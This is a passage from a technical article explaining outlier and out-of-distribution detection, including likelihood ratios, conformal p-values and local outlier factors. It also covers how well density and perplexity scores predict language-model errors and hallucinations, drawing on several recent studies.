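If 1% of inputs are neither cats nor dogs, most of the flagged inputs are unusual cats and dogs. If that share rises to 20%, most of the flagged inputs are neither, even though the detector and its threshold have not changed.

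A flag is evidence of foreign origin in every row. Foreign inputs are 90/5 = 18 times as likely to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds that an input is foreign by 18. If 1% of inputs are foreign, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. Two users with different proportions of foreign inputs could therefore get the same score for the same image and reasonably draw opposite conclusions about where it came from.

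### The law of likelihood

An input's low probability under the training distribution is not enough to conclude that it probably came from somewhere else. This inference resembles modus tollens, the valid argument that a hypothesis is false if it rules out an observation that then occurs. The philosopher Elliott Sober criticises the probabilistic version, in which the hypothesis only makes the observation improbable. For example, any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, but 1,000 tosses always produce one of these sequences, so its low probability is no evidence that the coin is biased.

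Sober instead favours the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named. Under this law, an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of that support. A low training density p(x) is therefore evidence against the input having come from the training distribution only if the input has a higher density q(x) under some alternative, so the relevant quantity is again the ratio q(x)/p(x).

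Zimek illustrates this with *Hadlum v. Hadlum*, a legal case from 1949. Mrs Hadlum gave birth 349 days after her husband left for military service, while the average pregnancy lasts 280 days. A bell curve fitted to 13,634 recorded pregnancies gave such a long one a very low probability. Mr Hadlum argued that the pregnancy had begun after he left, in which case its length could have been ordinary.

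Suppose the standard deviation is 13 days, so 349 days is 5.3 standard deviations above average. If the pregnancy began exactly 69 days after Mr Hadlum left, the density of the observed birth date is about 1.3 million times higher than if it began on the day he left. But this comparison uses the start date that best fits the birth date. If the pregnancy could have begun on any of the 349 days with equal probability, the ratio drops to about 120,000. It would drop further if very long pregnancies were more common than a bell curve predicts. The probability that Mr Hadlum was right also depends on how plausible his explanation was before anyone considered the birth date.

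Supporters of significance testing reply that their tests do not reject a hypothesis just because the exact outcome was improbable. They choose a statistic in advance, such as the number of heads, and reject the hypothesis only if the result is among, say, the most extreme 5%. A sequence with 600 heads in 1,000 tosses fails such a test because it is more than six standard deviations from the expected 500. A sequence with 500 heads passes, although both sequences are equally improbable. The test limits the rate of false alarms without requiring a precise alternative, which is an advantage when q(x) is unknown.

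However, the choice of statistic depends on what one suspects. Counting heads can reveal a biased coin, but 1,000 flips that alternate between heads and tails contain exactly 500 heads and pass the test. Low density is also a choice of statistic, and images of house numbers can pass a test based on it. A significance test can justify the suspicion in Hawkins's definition that a different mechanism produced the point, but concluding that one did requires a comparison with a specific alternative.

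### Conformal p-values

In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) define an outlier as a new observation that does not come from the same distribution as the reference data. Their method turns any score, including an estimated density, into a p-value without assuming that the data are Gaussian.

The user splits a clean dataset in two, fits the score s on one part and computes it for the n inputs in the other part, called the calibration set. If lower scores mean more unusual inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

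(1 + number of calibration inputs with a score of at most s(x)) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 calibration images have a lower density than the new image, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. As *ConfHit* (2026) notes, this guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Gradual changes in a camera's image quality would break this condition.

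The guarantee covers only false alarms. It holds even if the score is a random number unrelated to the image, in which case the test flags 5% of the airplanes, the same share as of the cats and dogs. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean the image has a 3% chance of being in-distribution. The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of animal separately, so hairless dogs could account for most of the false alarms.

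The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images, the false alarm rate for a given set is usually between 1.6% and 10%, and about one set in 40 gives a rate above 10%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment can make the test less likely to detect foreign inputs.

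When testing many inputs, users may care more about the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values can control the expected value of this share. For m inputs and a permitted share r, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k·r/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

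With 1,000 inputs and r = 10%, flagging 10 inputs requires p-values of 0.001 or less, while flagging 200 requires p-values of 0.02 or less. The threshold is therefore stricter when few inputs look unusual, which keeps ordinary inputs from making up most of those flagged. But a p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration inputs, and such a strict threshold may miss many foreign inputs.

Other procedures fail because the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they are correlated. One example is Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5% in large samples.

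### The local outlier factor

An outlier can be in a denser region than a point that is not an outlier. *A method for outlier detection based on cluster analysis* (2025) describes such a point, which is an outlier because its neighbours are much more crowded than it is. The local outlier factor (LOF) can detect such points because it compares each point's density with that of its neighbours.

Zimek gives the calculation. The user chooses a number of neighbours, k. The reachability distance from a point a to its neighbour b is the distance between them or the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. This keeps very small distances from dominating the result. The local density of a is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours, and

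LOF(a) = average local density of a's neighbours / local density of a

Suppose a tight cluster has 11 points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a loose cluster has 11 points at 100, 110, 120 and so on up to 200. One more point lies at 3. With k = 2, the results are:

| Point | Other points within 10 units | Local density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, middle of the tight cluster | 11 | 10 | 1 |
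| 3, just outside the tight cluster | 11 | 0.49 | 13.7 |
| 150, middle of the loose cluster | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The point at 3 has more neighbours within 10 units than any member of the loose cluster, and about five times the local density of the point at 150. A local density threshold that flags the point at 3 would also flag the entire loose cluster. LOF flags only the point at 3, because every other point has an LOF between 0.8 and 1.3.

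Ranking points by uncertainty can reverse their ranking as outliers. If the outcome hardly changes over 10 units, averaging the neighbours within that distance gives an estimate with variance σ²/11 at 3 and σ²/2 at 150. The estimate at 150 is less certain, even though the point there is not an outlier.

LOF does not establish where a point came from either, and it can miss contaminants that form a group. If two more points appear at 3.1 and 3.2, the three become each other's nearest neighbours, and their LOFs are all between 0.8 and 1.4. There is also no general threshold. Zimek points out that an LOF much greater than 1 indicates an outlier, but asks what "much greater" means.

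### Discard the point or collect more data?

Osborne and Overbay argue that the right response to an outlier depends largely on its cause. The researchers in the wage survey could correct the $42,000 because they knew how many hours and weeks the nurse worked. Osborne and Overbay recommend removing a point if it is an error that can't be corrected or if it comes from the wrong population, as the administrators did. They report that opinions differ widely on what to do with genuine extreme values.

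*On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) quotes an early rule that an observer may reject a measurement only if they had reason to doubt it before comparing it with the others. Under this rule, low density alone never justifies discarding a point.

*OB Stars in the Solar Neighborhood I* fits a model of two flat groups of stars. It treats any star below a density threshold as an outlier, fits the model without these stars, and then uses the new fit to reapply the threshold to the full sample. This protects the estimates from stars that belong to neither group, but it can also remove genuine members.

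Repeatedly removing outliers can discard genuine data and shrink the estimated standard deviation too far if the threshold is too strict. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, every point is genuine, and someone discards everything more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. This removes 5% of the data and lowers the estimated standard deviation to 0.88. If they keep applying the rule to the full sample with each new estimate, the standard deviation settles at about 0.73, and the rule discards about 15% of the data.

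Osborne and Overbay defend removing outliers with an experiment on survey data from 23,396 students. They drew samples of students with ordinary scores and added students with scores at least 3 standard deviations from the mean. Removing the added students brought the estimated correlations closer to the true ones 70% to 100% of the time. But the added students made up about 4% of each sample. In a normal distribution, only about 0.3% would be that far from the mean on any one variable. Part of the improvement may therefore come from removing students the experiment had over-represented.

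Removing rare but genuine examples from the training data makes a model worse where it already has the least data. If a team deletes the few hairless dogs from its training set because they look unusual, the estimated density around them falls further, and the detector becomes more likely to reject the next hairless dog. It would be better to keep these photographs, report more uncertainty for similar inputs and collect more examples. This would not work for a photograph of an airplane, because neither of the classifier's labels is correct for it.

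Collecting more data can also help establish where a point came from. If 0.1% of genuine inputs fall in a certain region, a sample of 3,000 new genuine inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one there. If none appear, it becomes more likely that the original point had a different source. If several do, the region is part of the training distribution, although the original point could still be a contaminant.

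Some points are worth investigating even when they clearly belong to the population. Osborne and Overbay mention women in Africa who lived with untreated HIV for years in good health, while most untreated women died fairly quickly. Researchers asked what made these women different. Discarding their data as errors would have removed the most interesting cases, and wider error bars would not have explained them.

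## Does a density score predict when a language model is wrong?

For language models, density scores are often good at detecting text from an unfamiliar source but usually poor at predicting which answers are wrong. Researchers test detection by comparing scores on texts from two sources, and error prediction by comparing scores on right and wrong answers within the same task. If low density were a reliable sign of uncertainty, a score that detects unfamiliar text well should also predict errors well.

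*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) connects epistemic uncertainty to hallucinations, which are claims that are false or that the supplied text does not support. A model is more likely to make something up when it has little information about the subject of a question. This is a reason to expect density scores to predict errors, but a density score measures how far a text is from a set of reference texts, not how much information the model has about the subject.

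### Building the score

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network computes a vector for every token. Computing a Mahalanobis distance therefore requires choosing a layer, a way to combine the token vectors, and a set of reference texts.

The usual approach averages one layer's vectors over all the tokens in a text, fits a Gaussian to the averages of the reference texts, and measures a new text's distance from their mean. The tokens can come from the input or the output. An input score is available before the model answers, but it is the same for every answer to a given question, so only an output score can distinguish a right answer to that question from a wrong one.

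The natural reference would be the model's training data, but these are often secret. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) add in *AP-OOD* that it is unclear what "the training distribution" means for a model trained in several phases. Researchers therefore usually fit the Gaussian to a sample from the task at hand. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) use 1,000 examples per task. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a background distribution, they use web pages from the C4 collection as the background.

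A large distance from the reference texts suggests a lack of knowledge only if those texts cover roughly what the model has learned. If they are all questions about medicines, for example, a question about the capital of France is far from them, but the model has probably seen the answer thousands of times. The reference texts are more likely to cover what the model has learned if it is a small model trained for one task than if it is a general chatbot.

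### Perplexity and distance

The obvious alternative to a density score is the model's own confidence in its output. Perplexity measures this as

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens))

where x is the input, T is the number of output tokens and yₜ is the token at position t. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives each a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10.

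In 2022, Ren and colleagues, who had also introduced the relative Mahalanobis distance, proposed using distances on averaged token vectors to detect out-of-distribution inputs to summarisation and translation models. According to Hofmann and colleagues, Ren's group found that perplexity was of limited use for this. Ren's group also described a common failure in which a model trained to summarise BBC articles responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

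Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in a similar setting, using PEGASUS, a summarisation model, trained on the BBC articles of the XSUM dataset. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing foreign texts from BBC articles.

| Foreign texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, input | Mahalanobis, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
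| Reddit posts | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The distance did better than perplexity on all four datasets. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing, so the model tended to be more confident on these articles than on the BBC articles. Stock sentences, like the one about copyright, could contribute to this because they are easy to predict.

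On translation from English to French, however, the two methods were about equally good, with an average AUROC over eight foreign datasets of 0.72 for perplexity and 0.71 for both versions of the distance. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to aleatoric uncertainty. An article has many good summaries, so a model can spread its probability over many next words even when it can summarize the article well. A sentence has fewer good translations, so a spread of probability is a clearer sign that the input is unfamiliar. This is plausible, but the translation model also differed from PEGASUS in its architecture and training, which could explain part of the difference.

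### What averaging over tokens loses

Two texts can contain different tokens and still have the same average token features. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, every text has two tokens with two features each. In-distribution texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while out-of-distribution texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance computed on these averages cannot separate them.

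Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The Mahalanobis distance can be written as a sum of squared differences along several directions w. For each direction, AP-OOD gives more weight to the tokens that point the same way:

weight of token t ∝ exp(β · wᵀzₜ)

Here zₜ is the token's vector, and β controls how unequal the weights are. With β = 0, all tokens count equally, and with as many directions as features the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. For the toy texts, w = (1, 1) and β = 1 give these values:

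| Text | wᵀz for its two tokens | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 2 and −2 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Foreign | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method trains only on in-distribution texts. It learns directions along which these texts all have similar weighted averages, and a penalty stops w from shrinking to zero. In the toy experiment, which used a slightly different weighting, a single learned direction separated the two kinds of text perfectly.

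AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7% with the input tokens of the summarisation model, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 12.9%, compared with 92.2%. Both methods had the same number of parameters, so the improvement did not come from a larger detector. The gain was smaller on translation, where AP-OOD lowered the average FPR95 with output tokens from 84.3% to 70.4%.

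These experiments tested only whether the score detects out-of-distribution text, not whether it detects wrong summaries or translations. Averaging could be an even bigger problem for finding errors. If a 200-token answer contains one wrong date, and the date is a single token, that token has only 0.5% of the weight in the average. Scoring each token separately could in principle locate the mistake, but only if the wrong date has an unusual vector.

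### Combining density with confidence

A density score cannot detect an ambiguous question about a familiar subject. In 2023, Artem Vazhentsev and others introduced hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), which combines a density score with a score based on the model's output probabilities. The two have different scales, so HUQ converts them to ranks first. Agnimo and colleagues give the version in LM-Polygraph, a software library that computes many uncertainty scores for language models:

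HUQ = ½ (rank by perplexity + rank by distance)

Each rank is the share of training examples with a score no higher than the new one. For example:

| Input | Rank by perplexity | Rank by distance | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Unfamiliar, with a confident answer | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 |
| Average in both respects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

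The ambiguous input would look safe by distance alone, and the unfamiliar one would look safe by perplexity alone. The combined score ranks both well above the clear input but only slightly above an average input, because weighting the two parts equally dilutes a high value in one of them.

### Abstaining from medical predictions

Medical classifiers are a fairly favourable test for density scores, because developers train them for one task and can use the training data as the reference. The table shows results for four tasks from the medical study by Vazhentsev and colleagues, on the same scale as before, where 0 is no better than withholding answers at random and 1 is the best possible result. The first task concerns deaths in hospital, the second is assigning diagnosis and treatment codes to patient records, and the other two are detecting signs of mental disorders in texts.

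| Task | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Robust Density Estimation | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Medical codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Depression, from essays | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Anxiety, from descriptions | −0.29 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

Density scores contain some information about errors here. For predictions of deaths in hospital, Robust Density Estimation, which reduces the number of features before fitting a Gaussian, did better than softmax confidence. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off, did slightly better still, at 0.49.

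No density score was reliable across tasks. Robust Density Estimation was far better than the Mahalanobis distance on the essays but worse on medical codes. The results for mental disorders also varied a lot between runs. On the anxiety descriptions, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.17.

Hybrid scores did best where both parts helped. On medical codes, combining the Mahalanobis distance with output probabilities gave 0.34, compared with about 0.25 for either alone. The best hybrid on the outpatient records used Robust Density Estimation, which reached only 0.17 by itself. Withholding the 40% of answers that this hybrid rated most uncertain raised accuracy by 15%. But on the anxiety descriptions, softmax confidence was so misleading that combining it with a density score made the results worse.

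The "best hybrid" column also overstates how well a hybrid would do in practice, because it reports whichever of six hybrids scored best. A hospital would have to choose one before seeing the results, using validation data.

### Forty-six scores on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on text generation, using LM-Polygraph's implementations. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and two sizes of Llama 2, all small and fairly old by 2026. AUROC here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

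The first task, RAGTruth, is to write summaries and answers based on a supplied text, and human annotators marked claims that the text did not support. A larger language model judged the answers in the other three tasks. PreciseWikiQA has short factual questions, and LongWiki requires long factual answers. NonExistentRefusal has questions about invented things, and the right response is to say that they are unknown. The table gives averages over the three models.

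| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust Density Estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| HUQ with Mahalanobis distance | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
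| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

None of the density scores did noticeably better than guessing on any task. The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that distances are best understood as signs of familiarity rather than of confidence in an answer. The model produces its false statements in the same way as its true ones, so there is no reason to expect the false ones to have unusual vectors.

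This would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but not 0.27. On RAGTruth, faithful answers tended to be further from the centre than hallucinated ones. Length may be part of the reason. For the larger Llama model, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. An average over many tokens varies less than an average over few, so long answers may lie closer to the centre. If so, a large distance is partly a sign of a short answer, which on this task is more often faithful. Comparing distances among answers of similar length would test this.

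The reference data may be another reason, since distance from it can predict errors only if most of its answers are correct. On NonExistentRefusal, the smaller Llama model failed to refuse in 96% of cases, and the other two models failed in 83% and 94%. If the examples used to fit the Gaussian had similar error rates, they were mostly wrong answers. A correct refusal would then be unusual, and its large distance would flag it as a likely error.

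The covariance matrix is probably another source of error. The two smaller models have 4,096 features per token, but the Gaussian was fitted to only 1,000 examples. As with the few-shot classifiers discussed earlier, the estimated variance is therefore zero in most directions. New answers can then be further from the centre than every training example, even if they are ordinary.

This would explain why HUQ had the same AUROC as perplexity to two decimal places on all four tasks. If every new answer is further away than all the training examples, every answer gets a distance rank of 1, and the combined ranking is the same as the ranking by perplexity. The experiment may therefore be a poor test of hybrid scores. But estimation error probably isn't the whole explanation for the weak density scores, because Robust Density Estimation, which reduces the number of features, did little better.

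Probability-based scores were not reliable either. The probability of the whole answer did well on short questions, but on LongWiki it was only slightly better than guessing. Rankings of the 46 scores also changed much more between tasks than between models, so a score that works on one task may fail on another, even with the same model.

### Distances that point the wrong way

A distance can rank inputs backwards even when the features contain useful information. Saghir (2026) studied this in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The study used nine numbers that mostly describe how the model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer, rather than the vectors of one layer. It fitted a mean and covariance to ordinary texts and treated a larger distance as more suspicious. The "foreign" texts were toxic messages, hate speech, spam,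 or attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, so the study tested whether distance detects such texts, not whether it predicts the model's errors.

A different distance-based score, adapted from a method for detecting hallucinations, mostly detected differences in message length. It separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length.

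The distance based on the nine numbers had another problem. On hate speech, its AUROC was 0.444 after matching for length, but a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers. The hateful messages had a centre further from the reference than ordinary messages did, but they were also more similar to each other. The average squared distance of a group is the sum of these two parts:

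average D² = D² of the group's centre + spread around that centre

For example, suppose texts have a single feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in ordinary texts and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in hate speech. The average squared distance from zero is 1 for ordinary texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for hate speech. If both groups are Gaussian, using the distance to detect hate speech gives an AUROC of 0.41. Ranking the texts by the feature itself gives 0.67, but this requires knowing that hate speech tends to have higher values.

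To test this explanation, Saghir moved the hateful messages' features away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. Matching the spread for spam, which was more spread out than ordinary messages, lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. This adjustment requires knowing which messages are hateful or spam, so it can help explain a failure but can't repair a detector.

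The distance also ranked ironic tweets backwards, with an AUROC of 0.435, and did slightly worse than guessing on toxic comments from a new source. But in ten further comparisons with other datasets, it did clearly better than guessing in five, and the other five were inconclusive. Whether the ranking reverses therefore depends on the kind of text, so flipping the score may not help.

Labelled examples can show whether large or small distances are suspicious. Using a separate labelled set for this purpose raised the average AUROC on the four original tasks from 0.575 to 0.625. Labelled errors could similarly help predict wrong answers, because a classifier trained on them can learn which changes in the features accompany mistakes, while a plain distance increases with any unusual change. However, the classifier may learn something specific to its training data. Saghir's linear classifier,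 trained on toxic messages and hate speech from two sources, reached an AUROC of only 0.555 on comments from the new source, which is compatible with guessing.

### Familiar mistakes

Suppose a model was trained on many web pages claiming that people use only 10% of their brains. A question about this resembles the training data, and the false answer uses common words, so both the distance and the perplexity may be low. HUQ would then give the answer a low uncertainty score too. Training on more pages with the same claim would make the model more confident in the false answer.

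Catching such a mistake requires comparing the answer with a reliable source. Agnimo and colleagues included AlignScore, a tool that checks whether one text supports another. With the correct answers as its reference, it reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on the short factual questions, compared with 0.75 for the best uncertainty scores. The comparison is unfair, because a user who already had the correct answers would not need the model, but it indicates how much information about errors the uncertainty scores missed.

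Familiarity can even make an error more likely. Kang and colleagues describe hallucinations in which a model ignores the text it was given and relies on what it learned in training. For example, a document might say that a company has a new director, but the model's training data often mentioned the previous one. The more the training data covered the company, the more likely the model may be to name the previous director.

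Conversely, a density score may reject a simple sum written in an unusual style, even though the model gets it right.

A density score is most likely to predict whether a language model is correct when the model's errors come mainly from gaps in its training data. The reference texts must also resemble the training data, and the answers the model learned must be mostly right. A summariser trained on BBC articles nearly meets these conditions when it is given a CNN article. A general chatbot answering common questions about health or history does not, because its mistakes may come from false claims that appeared many times in its training data.
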